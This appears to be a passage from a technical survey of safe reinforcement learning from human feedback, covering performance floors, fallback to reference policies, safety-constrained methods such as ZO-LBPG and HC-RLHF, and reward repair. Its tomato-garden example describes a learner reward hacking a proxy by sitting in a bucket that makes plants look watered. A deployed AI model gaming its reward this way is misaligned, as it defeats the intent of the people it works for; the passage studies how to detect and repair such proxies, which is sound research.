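leaving out logarithmic factors. Here $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions, $H$ the number of steps in an episode and $K$ the number of episodes. The first term is the best that any learner can achieve even without a floor. The last term is the cost of the floor. It depends on how far the reference falls short of the best policy ($\Delta_0$) and on how far the floor lies below the reference ($\kappa$), but not on the number of episodes. When $\kappa$ is small, halving it makes the cost up to four times as large. A floor at exactly the reference's own return makes the bound infinite, because it leaves no room for trying anything that might be worse.

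The experiments used small, randomly generated environments with five states, five actions and three steps per episode. Neither algorithm fell below the performance floor in any setting, while an unconstrained learner did so early on. OptPess-LP, one of two older safe-learning methods in the comparison, never moved away from the reference policy, so it stayed safe but learned nothing useful.

Li and colleagues also considered the case where the reference policy is unavailable and there are only records of its past runs. Their learner extracts a cautious policy from the records and falls back on that. The same guarantees hold if there are enough records, and more are needed the closer the reference policy's performance is to the floor. The experiment used 5,000 and 8,000 recorded runs for a world with five states.

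### When going back is too late

Falling back on the reference policy helps only if it still works when it takes over. In episodic tasks, each episode starts afresh, so a bad one doesn't affect the next. Most physical systems don't reset like this. Garcelon and colleagues point out that an action can look safe for a single step but lead to states where even the reference policy can't recover a good return.

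Their proof for continuing tasks excludes such states by assuming that, under any policy, the system eventually gets from any state to any other. The guarantee weakens as the longest of these journeys gets longer. The assumption suits their stockroom example, because a shop that orders too much stock eventually sells it, but it fails for a robot that can break its own arm or a patient who can die.

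Assigning a large negative value to such an outcome doesn't solve the problem. If the worst case is −1,000 instead of 0, the rule requires 1,009 reference episodes before one exploratory episode, but after that it still permits the disaster.

A more recent method, from *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026), checks before the learner acts whether the reference could still recover. The reference is a conservative policy learned from a simulator or from old data, and the requirement is a limit on total cost, which is separate from the return. At each step, the algorithm adds the cost so far in the episode to a cautious prediction of the cost of taking the learner's next action and then following the reference. The learner acts if the sum is under the limit; otherwise the reference acts.

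For example, suppose the cost limit is 25, the cost so far is 10, and there is no discounting. If the predicted further cost is 12, the learner may act, because the total would be 22. If the prediction is 18, the total would be 28, so the reference policy takes over. Each permitted action therefore leaves the system in a state from which we can expect the reference policy to finish within the limit. The prediction includes a penalty for uncertainty, which raises the predicted cost of unfamiliar actions.

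The learner does its riskier practice inside a learned model of the world. A practice run ends when the reference policy would have taken over, and the learner receives as reward a conservative estimate of what the reference would have earned from there. The learner therefore gains by avoiding the handover only where it can safely earn more than the reference.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. They assume, among other things, that the reference itself is within the limit, that the world changes smoothly as actions change, and that the model's uncertainty estimates are right. They tested the method on a small remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. In five repetitions, starting from a policy trained in a simulator, the car roughly doubled its reward while the measured cost stayed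 within the limit throughout. This test on a physical car is stronger evidence than another grid-world experiment would be. But the method can still allow an irreversible action if the model's prediction about it is wrong and the estimated uncertainty is low. It also relies on resets between episodes, and Wendl and colleagues list learning from a single run without resets as an open problem. This kind of fallback is unavailable when even the reference's next action is dangerous.

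### A floor from comparisons alone

People who compare two runs don't score either one, so the returns in the examples above wouldn't be available. The percentage floor can't be used either, because it depends on where the reward scale has its zero, which comparisons can't determine. A floor based on comparisons has to be an allowed drop, for example "at most 1 below the reference".

The difference comes from running the Bradley–Terry formula backwards. If people prefer the learner's run to the reference's run with probability $p$, then

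$$r(\tau_{\text{learner}}) - r(\tau_{\text{ref}}) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A preference rate of 27%, for example, means that the learner's return is lower by about 1. Zhang and Ying (2024), in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, use this conversion to train a policy without a reward model. They change the policy slightly, have people compare runs from both versions, convert the preference rates into a difference in return, and move the policy in the better direction. The same calculation can compare a learner with a fixed reference policy.

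The accuracy of the estimated difference between two runs depends on how one-sided the answers are. The table gives the approximate number of answers about a single pair needed for a standard error of 0.2. The last column shows how often 100 answers would all favour the better run.

| True difference | Better run preferred | Answers needed | Chance that 100 answers all agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100 | about 0 |
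| 1 | 73% | 130 | about 0 |
| 3 | 95% | 550 | 0.8% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 3,800 | 51% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 550,000 | 99.5% |

When all the answers agree, the formula gives an infinite difference, so we can conclude only that the gap is large. Zhang and Ying's small changes tend to keep the two versions close, where the estimate works best. A fallback can't assume they are close, because it exists for cases where the learner might do far worse than the reference.

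Policies also vary from run to run, which can make preference comparisons misleading. Suppose the reference always earns 10, while the learner earns 11 in eight runs out of ten and 0 in the other two. The learner's average is 8.8, which breaks a floor of 9. Yet people prefer the learner's run 58% of the time, which the formula converts to an estimated advantage of 0.34 for the learner. The estimate is wrong because a disastrous run loses only one comparison, the same as a slightly worse run.

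The proper calculation estimates the difference for each pair of runs separately and then averages the estimates, so several people have to judge each pair. With perfect estimates, this gives the right answer, −1.2. But with 20 people per pair, all 20 will almost certainly prefer the reference to a run that earned 0. A common fix for unanimous answers is to add half a vote to each side, which turns the true difference of −10 into −3.7. The average is then about +0.06, and the learner still seems no worse than the reference. About 4,000 people would have to judge each disastrous pair before the estimate fell to the performance floor. Asking people directly whether a run was harmful would take far fewer people, which is one reason to measure safety separately from preference.

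Careless answers make this worse. If people answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, even the worst run wins 5% of its comparisons, so the plain formula never gives a difference below −2.9. A designer who knows the error rate can correct for it, but still has to assume the shape of the whole curve. In *Sign-SZPO*, Zhang and Ying call assuming a known formula restrictive because human preferences are complex, and they study learning without one. When the formula is unknown, the answers may still show which of two runs is better, but enforcing an allowed drop of 1 requires knowing how much better it is.

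### Testing a policy before anyone uses it

The decision to fall back must also come before the learner acts, but people can compare the learner's runs only afterwards. One way around this is to work from existing comparisons and test a new policy before it acts.

*High-Confidence Policy Improvement from Human Feedback* (Tse, Thomas and Niekum, 2025) presents an algorithm of this kind, POSTPI (Policy Optimization and Safety Test for Policy Improvement). The user supplies a set of preferences, any initial policy, and a confidence level $1-\delta$. POSTPI guarantees that the probability of returning a policy worse than the initial one, under the unobserved true reward, is at most $\delta$. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh) earlier gave a similar guarantee for data that include rewards, with a user-chosen minimum return as the baseline instead of the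 initial policy. Tse and colleagues prove their guarantee and report that POSTPI reliably met it in Safety Gymnasium, a suite of simulated tasks for research on safe learning.

This result is promising for RLHF, which normally comes with no such guarantee, but it is narrower than the title may suggest. With $\delta$ at 0.05, up to one use of the procedure in twenty may return a worse policy, and the guarantee doesn't limit how much worse. Always returning the initial policy would also satisfy the guarantee, so POSTPI's value depends on how often it finds a real improvement. If the initial policy is dangerous, the new one may be equally dangerous.

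Related methods test for harm instead of return. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies a statistical test to a language model's expected harmfulness. Its guarantee assumes that users' prompts after release resemble those in training. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) first runs a safe policy and records the rewards and losses. It then trains an improved policy on some of these runs and uses the others to calibrate that policy to a chosen level of risk.

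Testing a policy in advance requires more of the reference than using the reference as a fallback does. Garcelon and colleagues note that methods that learn only from a reference's recorded runs need runs varied enough to evaluate policies that behave differently, so the reference itself must often explore a good deal. The old robot that waters the same three plants would be an adequate fallback, but a thousand recordings of it would contain no evidence about a policy that waters the others.

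## Starting from a safe policy and staying inside the safety limits

A performance floor limits how much return a learner may give up. A designer can also limit harm, for example by setting thresholds for toxicity or privacy violations. The strictest rule, which Chen and colleagues call *safe exploration*, applies these limits to every policy that runs during training, including altered copies of the learner that run only to collect feedback. Each policy must meet the limits on its own, whereas a cumulative budget would let a large margin in one policy offset a shortfall in another.

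Most methods with limits on harm guarantee less than this. Some only get closer to meeting the limits as training goes on, and others test only the finished model.

### Correcting violations after they happen

*Safe RLHF*, a method that Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, asks people two questions about each pair of answers: which is more helpful, and which is more harmful. Developers fit a reward model to the replies about helpfulness and a cost model to the replies about harm. As *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) explains, training then maximizes the average reward while trying to keep the average cost at or below a limit $d$. It does so by putting a price $\lambda$ on cost:

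$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r - \lambda\,(c - d)\,\right]$$

The penalty weight rises while the policy is over the safety limit and falls while it is under. Researchers call methods that adjust the policy and the penalty weight together *primal-dual*.

A policy with one adjustable number, $\theta$, shows what can go wrong. Suppose its reward is $\theta$ and its constraint margin is $1-\theta$, so the best safe policy has $\theta = 1$. Training starts with $\theta$ and the constraint's Lagrange multiplier both at zero. The multiplier stays at zero until $\theta$ passes 1 and then grows, but $\theta$ keeps rising until the multiplier reaches 1. If both change at the same speed in very small steps, $\theta$ reaches 2, falls back to 0 and repeats this swing forever. The margin averages zero over each swing, but half the policies break the limit. Making the multiplier change 100 times as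 fast shrinks the swings to between 0.9 and 1.1 but doesn't change that fraction. This is a hard case for the method because the reward is linear, and curvature would damp the swings.

Liu, Kline and Wei (2026), in *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove this kind of average guarantee. Their algorithms learn directly from people's answers, without reward or cost models. In the faster of the two, the average harmlessness of all the policies run so far may fall below the threshold by an amount that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of updates. Errors from using a limited number of judges and cutting runs short add to this shortfall. Individual policies may be well below the threshold.

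The proof only requires that some policy satisfies the safety limits by a positive margin, and that the designer knows roughly how large that margin is, to cap the weight on the safety constraint. The designer doesn't need to know which policy it is. The faster algorithm starts with a policy that chooses all actions with equal probability, whether or not that policy is safe.

### Testing only the finished model

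*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* presents HC-RLHF, which keeps Safe RLHF's learned reward and cost models and adds a final safety test. Developers set some prompts aside and train on the rest under a deliberately strict limit on the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation. They then run the trained model on the held-out prompts and calculate an upper confidence bound on its average cost. If the bound is within the limit, the procedure returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developers may go back to the base model.

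HC-RLHF returns an unsafe model with probability at most $\delta$, which the developers choose. In 30 trials with a small language model and $\delta = 0.1$, it returned no unsafe models. This is consistent with the guarantee but weak evidence for it, since a true failure rate of nearly 10% would produce no unsafe models in 30 trials about one time in twenty. Every candidate model passed the safety test, so these trials didn't show whether the test would reject an unsafe one. In single runs at five increasingly strict safety limits, HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the strictest two.

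The extra caution didn't make the answers less helpful. GPT-4 rated HC-RLHF's answers more helpful than Safe RLHF's on 55 of 100 prompts and less helpful on 30.

The certificate depends on the learned cost model because the test uses that model's scores. If the cost model doesn't detect a kind of harm, the test won't either. HC-RLHF also doesn't guarantee the safety of policies that ran before the test.

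### How a learner can stay inside the limits

Chen and colleagues' method is called ZO-LBPG, short for Zeroth-Order Log-Barrier Policy Gradient. "Zeroth-order" means that it finds out how to improve a policy by trying small changes and measuring the results. Its starting point is a reference policy with known positive margins, such as a model that has been through supervised fine-tuning. Each update then has five steps:

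1. Run the current policy many times and have several people judge whether each run is acceptable on each harmlessness measure.
2. Convert their answers into an estimate of each margin, and subtract an allowance for error.
3. Make many slightly altered copies of the policy, each changed in a different random direction. Run each copy once and have people compare its run with one from the first step, for helpfulness and for harmlessness.
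4. Use the comparisons to estimate which change to the policy would raise the objective fastest.
5. Change the policy in that direction, by an amount small enough to keep every margin positive.

The first step is needed because comparing two runs doesn't show whether both are acceptable or both are harmful. Chen and colleagues assume that the chance of an "acceptable" verdict is a logistic function of how far the run's harmlessness score is above the threshold. A run at the threshold has a 50% chance of being judged acceptable, and a run about 0.4 above it has a 60% chance.

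In the third step, the altered copy uses the same random numbers as the run it is compared with. For a language model, this means picking each token with the same random draw. The two responses are then identical until the policies first choose different tokens, so chance accounts for less of the difference between them. For a robot, random events in its surroundings would also have to match. In the tomato garden, the same plants would have to dry out at the same steps, which a designer can arrange in a simulator but not in a real garden.

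Liu and colleagues' second algorithm also compares a policy with an altered copy, but it uses only one random direction per update. People's judgments of the runs can therefore show the slope only in that direction, no matter how many people judge. The errors cancel out over many updates, which is enough for a guarantee about averages. Chen and colleagues need every update to be safe, so they give each pair its own direction.

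### The barrier and the step size

ZO-LBPG keeps away from the limits by adding the logarithm of each margin to the objective:

$$\max_\theta \; V_r(\theta) + \eta \sum_i \log\left(V_{g_i}(\theta) - b_i\right)$$

Here $V_r$ is the policy's average helpfulness, $V_{g_i}$ its average score on harmlessness measure $i$, and $b_i$ the threshold for that measure. The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as a margin approaches zero, so it acts as a barrier. The weight $\eta$ sets how far from the limit the barrier begins to matter.

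In the example with one adjustable number, the objective is $\theta + \eta \log(1-\theta)$, and its slope is $1 - \eta/(1-\theta)$. With $\eta = 0.1$, the slope is zero at $\theta = 0.9$, which leaves a margin of 0.1. At $\theta = 0.5$ the slope is 0.8, so training moves towards the limit. At $\theta = 0.99$ it is −9, so training moves strongly away from the limit. The barrier lowers the reward by 0.1 here. A smaller $\eta$ would lower it less but let the policy settle closer to the limit.

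A large step can jump over the barrier, so Chen and colleagues limit the size of each step. No step may reduce any margin by more than half, and each must be short enough for the objective to increase. The table applies their rule to the example, assuming perfect estimates.

| Updates | $\theta$ | Margin | Slope of the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
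| 3 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| 20 | 0.895 | 0.105 | 0.05 |

The first two updates each halve the margin. After that, the other cap applies and progress slows. The algorithm stops after 20 updates, when the slope has fallen below half of $\eta$.

When the margin is estimated, the algorithm settles a little further from the limit. If the error allowance is 0.02, it treats a margin of 0.12 as 0.10 and stops there. Underestimating the margin strengthens the push away from the limit, so this error favors safety.

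### The guarantee and its price

Chen and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every version of the policy keeps every margin above a fixed positive amount, and every altered copy keeps at least half that amount. The amount shrinks exponentially as harmlessness measures are added, and with three measures it is at most about $\eta/100{,}000$. The guarantee therefore keeps the policies within the safety limits, but they may be very close to those limits.

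They also prove that the final policy comes close to the best safe one. If $\varepsilon$ is the accepted shortfall in reward (up to constants and a logarithm) and $d$ is the number of adjustable parameters, the cost is on the order of

$$\varepsilon^{-6} + d^3\varepsilon^{-5} \;\text{ trajectories} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \varepsilon^{-8} + d^5\varepsilon^{-7} \;\text{ human judgements,}$$

leaving out logarithmic factors. Most of the first judgement term comes from measuring the margins. The barrier divides by the margin, which magnifies errors near the limit, so the margins have to be accurate to about $\varepsilon^2$. This takes on the order of $\varepsilon^{-4}$ runs per update, with $\varepsilon^{-2}$ judges for each run, over $\varepsilon^{-2}$ updates. Halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies this term by 256.

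Chen and colleagues' observation that the leading terms don't depend on $d$ is true as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero, but misleading for any realistic case. With 8 parameters and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the first judgement term is $10^8$ and the second is about $3 \times 10^{11}$. The first term is larger only when $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.00003. These figures ignore the constants, so they aren't forecasts, but they suggest that training all the weights of a language model this way would be impractical.

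Large differences in return are very hard to measure from one-sided answers (see the table of answers needed for a floor). Chen and colleagues avoid infinite estimates by limiting how steeply the conversion from answers to scores can rise, but this steepness is a hidden constant in their sample sizes, which grow with its square. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the steepness is about 790 with a discount factor of 0.85, and about $10^{43}$ with a discount factor of 0.99 unless the scores are rescaled.

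### Two experiments

In their first experiment, Chen and colleagues compared ZO-LBPG with Liu and colleagues' second algorithm over 2,000 updates and ten repetitions. They used a randomly generated world with six states, three actions and three harmlessness measures that partly conflicted with helpfulness. Both methods started from a policy that chose actions at random, with safety margins of 0.52, 0.40 and 0.26. The experiment used 64 simulated judges per question in the low-noise setting and 8 in the high-noise setting, which also used a quarter as many runs.

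| Method | Noise | Learner policies over a limit | Worst margin of any policy run | Final reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZO-LBPG | Low | 0% | +0.052 | 0.58 |
| ZO-LBPG | High | 0% | +0.048 | 0.93 |
| Primal-dual | Low | 66.6% | −0.192 | 0.08 |
| Primal-dual | High | 68.9% | −0.242 | 0.18 |

The reward gap, or distance from the best safe policy, started at 1.44. ZO-LBPG closed about 60% of it with low noise and 35% with high noise, compared with 94% and 87% for the primal-dual method. Staying safe during training therefore reduced the reward a lot. Using independent random numbers instead of shared ones raised ZO-LBPG's low-noise gap to 0.65 but caused no violations. Doubling the number of compared pairs lowered the gap to 0.48.

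The primal-dual method's average margin in the second half of training was close to zero, as its theory predicts. Chen and colleagues tried several step sizes for it, and all of them produced violations. They don't report a version with a stricter threshold, which would be a useful comparison. The worst violation was 0.24, so a buffer of about that size might have kept the swings inside the real limits with less loss of reward. But a designer couldn't know the right buffer in advance, and the smallest starting margin left little room for one.

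In the second experiment, Chen and colleagues froze Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with about three billion parameters, and trained an add-on with only eight. Scores from two other models determined the answers of 256 simulated judges per question. Training started from a policy with a helpfulness score of 2.39 and a margin of about 0.89, and lasted 300 updates.

| Method | Helpfulness at the end | Policies with a negative estimated margin | Worst estimated margin |
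|---|---|---|---|
| ZO-LBPG | 2.74 | 0% | +0.025 |
| Primal-dual | 2.94 | 43.5% | −0.51 |
| No safety limit | 3.52 | 91.7% | −1.03 |

The lowest of about 900 margin estimates for ZO-LBPG was +0.025, with a standard error of about 0.05, so on its own it can't show that the policy was safe. But the margin settled near 0.17, and with that many estimates, random error alone would produce a lowest value near 0.025. The evidence that the altered copies were safe is weaker, because each copy produced only one response per update. Chen and colleagues could therefore check only the copies' average margin, and one unsafe copy among 512 would hardly have changed it.

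Counting only its safe policies, the primal-dual method still had an average helpfulness of 2.86, higher than ZO-LBPG's 2.74. ZO-LBPG's restrictions are therefore worthwhile only when the training runs themselves can do harm. Otherwise, a developer would do better to train with the primal-dual method and test the result.

The number of judgements also rules out human judges for now. By the algorithm's count, one run of the language-model experiment used about 157 million judgements. At three seconds each, they would take one person working full time about 65 years.

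### What the guarantee takes for granted

The starting margin has to be known before training begins. Suppose harmlessness scores have a standard deviation of 1 from run to run, and the judges measure them perfectly. Showing with 95% confidence that a margin of 0.1 is above zero takes about 270 runs, and a margin of 0.02 takes about 6,800. Unless records of the policy's past use exist, those runs happen before anyone knows that it is safe. The proof also requires $\eta$ to be no larger than the starting margin, so a reference policy that barely meets the limits requires a small $\eta$ and a lot of data. In the language experiment, Chen and colleagues gave the starting policy its margin by steering it in a "safety direction", which they extracted from 256 pairs of safe and unsafe responses.

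The judges must also share the designer's threshold. If they are slightly too lenient and approve a borderline response 55% of the time instead of 50%, every margin looks 0.2 larger than it is, which is more than the 0.17 margin at which the language model settled. Careless answers can also hide rare disasters. For example, a policy that scores 0.4 above the threshold in nine runs out of ten and 5 below it in the tenth has a true margin of −0.14, but if judges answer at random 10% of the time, the estimate is about +0.04. The simulated judges in both experiments followed the assumed formula exactly, so neither experiment tested the effect of such errors.

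Helpfulness and harmlessness must change smoothly as the policy's parameters change, and the designer must know an upper bound on their curvature. Otherwise, a step that looks short enough may cross the safety boundary. Chen and colleagues show that this condition holds for several simple kinds of policy, which do not include large neural networks. In their experiments, they set the bound at five times the largest curvature they measured. Measuring curvature requires trying out different policies, which a designer with a dangerous system wants to avoid. The proof also assumes that, near the safety limits, some change to the parameters always improves all the tight margins at once. This assumption fails if reducing one kind of harm always increases another.

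The experiments didn't meet the conditions for the formal guarantee. The proof allows a total failure probability of up to $\delta$ times the number of updates. Chen and colleagues set $\delta$ at 0.05 for 2,000 updates, which makes that limit 100, far above 1. The absence of violations is encouraging, but the theorem doesn't explain it.

The safety limits apply to average scores, so a policy can meet them and still give some harmful responses. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) mentions a newer method, RAD, that constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average. This could rule out some policies that have an acceptable average but give a few terrible responses.

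### A safe start that teaches little

ZO-LBPG uses the reference policy only as a starting point. People never compare the learner with it after the first update, so the reference policy doesn't have to produce instructive runs or be especially helpful, and even a chatbot that refuses almost every request could qualify.

However, learning would be slow to start from such a chatbot, because nearly every altered copy would give the same refusal and people would have nothing to compare. Chen and colleagues had a related problem when they first chose their eight adjustable numbers from the structure of the model's weights. Changing those numbers altered almost every response but hardly affected helpfulness or harmlessness, so they used labelled examples to find directions that affected these qualities.

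Small changes also limit how much can be learned from each comparison. When two runs share random numbers, many pairs may be identical. When the runs differ by only 0.05 in return, people pick the better one 51% of the time.

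## Why a trajectory from the reference policy can make a more informative comparison

Comparing the learner with a reference policy usually gives people more to judge than comparing it with a slightly altered copy of itself. Their answers may also improve the reward model, depending on how the two runs differ, what the model already predicts, and how training uses the answers.

### How much one label can teach

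Suppose a run's return is a weighted sum of measurable features, $r(\tau) = w \cdot \phi(\tau)$. In the tomato garden, the features might be the number of plants watered and the number of steps spent in the bucket, and the weights $w$ give the value of each. For this simplified case, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, give the information about the weights in one label as

$$\mathcal{I} = p(1-p)\, x x^{\top}, \qquad x = \phi(\tau_1) - \phi(\tau_2),$$

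where $p$ is the Bradley–Terry probability that people prefer the first run. Statisticians call this the *Fisher information*. The larger it is for a weight, the more precisely such labels determine that weight.

The factor $p(1-p)$ is the variance of the answer, which is 0.25 when both answers are equally likely and close to zero when almost everyone agrees. Shen and colleagues compare a one-sided pair to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which shows little about how good either player is.

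The other factor, the *outer product* $xx^{\top}$, is a table of the products of every pair of feature differences, including each difference with itself. If both runs contain the same amount of a feature, that feature's row and column are all zeros, so the label provides no information about the feature's weight.

These factors conflict because a larger difference between the runs also makes the answer more one-sided. The table shows the result for a single feature with a true weight of 1.

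| Feature difference | Better run preferred | $p(1-p)$ | Information about the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 52% | 0.249 | 0.0025 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.076 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 0.0045 |

In the most informative pair here, people pick the better run about 92% of the time. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) also recommends comparing responses that are fairly close in reward. Shen and colleagues tested eight rules for choosing pairs on two datasets and three language models. Two rules from the classical theory of experimental design did best.

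### Hard for the learner to predict, easy for a person to answer

An answer can be uncertain because the learner doesn't know what the person wants or because the person can't tell the trajectories apart. Only the first kind of uncertainty is useful. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a household robot learning how fast to reach for a plate. If any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second might be right, the comparison that splits the range most evenly is 4.9 against 5.1, and nobody can see the difference. The paper proves that *volume removal*, a popular rule for choosing questions, gives its highest possible score to showing the same trajectory twice.

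Their alternative is to maximize the expected information gain:

$$\text{gain} = H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}_w\big[H(\text{answer} \mid w)\big]$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is at most 1 bit for a choice between two runs. The first term is the learner's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew the person's weights exactly, because people are inconsistent. For two identical runs, both terms are 1 bit, so the gain is zero. If half the plausible weights make one run clearly better and half make the other clearly better, the learner can't predict the answer but the person is sure of it, so the gain is 1 bit, the most one answer can provide.

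*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) tested the two rules on people, who each answered 15 questions chosen by volume removal and 15 chosen by information gain. Several of the volume-removal questions showed runs that people couldn't tell apart, while the information-gain questions did not.

Inattention also makes answers uncertain without making them informative. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that a completely random label can contain almost no information about the difference in reward. In its model, information grows with the square of attention when attention is low. If a distracted judge behaves as if every difference in reward were half its true size, each label provides about a quarter as much information. A pair with an obvious difference therefore has a practical advantage that the Fisher formula leaves out.

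### What two runs of the same policy leave out

Once a policy has learned to exploit the proxy, its runs tend to share the same fault. Suppose one learner run in the garden waters one plant and another waters two, and each then spends 90 steps in the bucket. A reference run waters three plants and never enters the bucket. The true reward is 1 per plant watered, and the proxy adds 1 for every step in the bucket.

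The two learner runs spent equally long in the bucket, so comparing them gives no information about it. The true difference between the better learner run and the reference run is only 1, so 73% of people prefer the reference. The information this comparison gives about the bucket's weight is $90^2 \times 0.197$, or about 1,600.

A learner can't calculate this number because it doesn't know the true weights. Methods that choose pairs by Fisher information use the reward model's predictions instead. The proxy scores the learner's run at 92 and the reference's at 3, so $p(1-p)$ is less than $10^{-38}$ and the pair appears to carry almost no information. Expected information gain is a better measure only if the learner has some doubt about the proxy. It is 0.29 bits if the learner assigns a 10% chance to the bucket being worth nothing, but zero if it has no doubt. The best argument for a fixed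 reference is probably that it gets people to judge behaviour the reward model is confidently wrong about, without relying on the model's uncertainty to select the pair.

In Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' version of the garden, another method, Residual Reward Modeling, compared only the learner's own runs. The robot went straight to the cell that made all the tomatoes look watered, passing at most three plants on the way. The simulated judge preferred the runs that watered more of those three, so the reward for watering them went up and the next robot took the same route. The plants in the top half of the garden remained unexplored, and further labels didn't help.

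A reference run exposes a fault only if the reference doesn't share it. An old robot that also spent 90 steps in the bucket would be no use. A robot that stood still all day would avoid the bucket, but people would usually agree with the proxy and prefer the learner's run, which at least waters two plants. The only sign of a problem would be that about 12% of answers favoured the idle robot, when the proxy predicts almost none.

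Pairing the learner's trajectory with one from a safe reference policy doesn't make the learner's trajectory any safer. The trajectory that best exposes a bad proxy reward comes from a policy trained to exploit that reward.

### Repairing a proxy instead of replacing it

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues built a method around such comparisons, called Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR). It keeps the designer's proxy and learns a correction $g$ to add to it:

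$$\hat r(s,a,s') = \hat r_{\text{proxy}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s')$$

The correction is a neural network that depends on the state, the action and the next state. It may be much simpler than the full reward, since the garden's proxy is wrong only about the bucket. PBRR repeats four steps:

1. Train a policy to maximize the current reward, which at the start is the uncorrected proxy.
2. Run this policy and the reference policy the same number of times, and have people compare every learner run with every reference run.
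3. Fit a new correction to all the answers collected so far.
4. Add the correction to the original proxy and return to the first step.

In the garden, 19 runs of each policy give 361 comparisons per round. They contain less information than 361 separate pairs would, because they come from only 38 runs.

One comparison can't show which part of the reward to change. In the garden example, an answer in favour of the reference is evidence that one extra plant is worth more than 90 steps in the bucket. The model can fit that answer by lowering the value of the bucket or by raising the value of what the reference did. PBRR adds two terms to the usual loss to favour lowering:

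$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1 \, \underset{\text{agree}}{\text{mean}}\left[g(\tau_1)^2 + g(\tau_2)^2\right] + \lambda_2 \, \underset{\text{disagree}}{\text{mean}}\left[g(\tau_{\text{preferred}})^2\right]$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}$ is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, and $g(\tau)$ is the total correction along a run. The "agree" average covers pairs that the original proxy ranks the same way as the person, and it discourages correcting either run. The "disagree" average covers pairs that the proxy ranks wrongly, and it discourages correcting the preferred run but lets the model lower the rejected run's reward.

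In a small example, the proxy assigns a reward of 5 to the learner's run, 3 to the reference run and 4 to an untried run. A person prefers the reference run, and each correction below makes the reference run's reward 2 higher than the learner's.

| Run | Original proxy | Raise the reference | Change both equally | Lower the learner's run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner's run (rejected) | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
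| Reference run (preferred) | 3 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Untried run | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| What the next policy does | The rejected run | Copies the reference | Copies the reference | The untried run |

All three corrections fit the answer equally well. The ordinary loss raises one reward and lowers the other with equal force, so if the model can adjust each run's reward separately, it changes both by the same amount and the next policy copies the reference. The extra terms favour the correction in the last column, where the learner abandons its bad approach and tries something new.

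Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues saw the same thing in the garden environment. Their reference policy watered only three plants, and people mostly preferred its runs in the early rounds. With the ordinary loss, the learner started visiting those three plants and never explored the right-hand side of the garden.

The extra terms assume that the proxy is *optimistic*, meaning it may overvalue a behaviour but doesn't undervalue one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say most known cases of reward hacking fit this description, but their insulin proxy doesn't, because it penalizes good treatment for being expensive. To allow for such cases, both weights start from 10 divided by the number of agreeing pairs, so they shrink as the proxy improves.

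The "agree" term also assumes that if a proxy ranks a pair of runs correctly, it has given both the right reward. This is often false, since the gap between the two rewards can be badly wrong even when their order is correct.

Even when the model correctly lowers the reward for a run, it may penalize the wrong part of the run. If the learner waters two plants on its way to the bucket, the model might lower the reward for watering the plants. The extra terms directly protect only the transitions in runs they cover, so a reference that waters other plants may not prevent this mistake. Shorter clips would make the cause easier to identify, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used whole runs in most tasks because simulated judges that add up the reward in short clips don't match human judgments well.

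### One comparison instead of fifty

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that PBRR can be much faster than comparing random behaviours. Their example is a problem with a single decision. With 100 actions, it works as follows:

- The proxy gives action 1 the highest reward and action 100 the next highest.
- In truth, action 100 is the best and action 2 comes next.
- The reference policy always takes action 2.
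- People always pick the better action.

PBRR starts with action 1, which has the highest proxy reward, and compares it with action 2. People prefer action 2, so the correction lowers action 1's reward below action 2's and leaves the other rewards unchanged. Action 100, the best action, now has the highest reward, so the learner has found it after one comparison.

The competing method picks two of the 100 actions at random each time and uses the same correction rule. Only a pair that includes action 1 can remove it from the top. The chance of drawing such a pair is 2 in 100, so it takes 50 comparisons on average to get one. Removing action 1 may take longer, because the other action must also be better than action 1.

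The example favours PBRR in several ways. Most of the gain comes from testing the proxy's top-ranked action, which doesn't require a reference. Suppose a method compared action 1 with a random other action each time. If action 1 is truly the 50th best, about half of the other actions beat it, so finding a better one takes about two comparisons on average. The reference saves only one of those comparisons. If action 1 is the third best, only two actions beat it, and the average rises to about 50. A good reference therefore helps most when few actions beat the proxy's top-ranked one.

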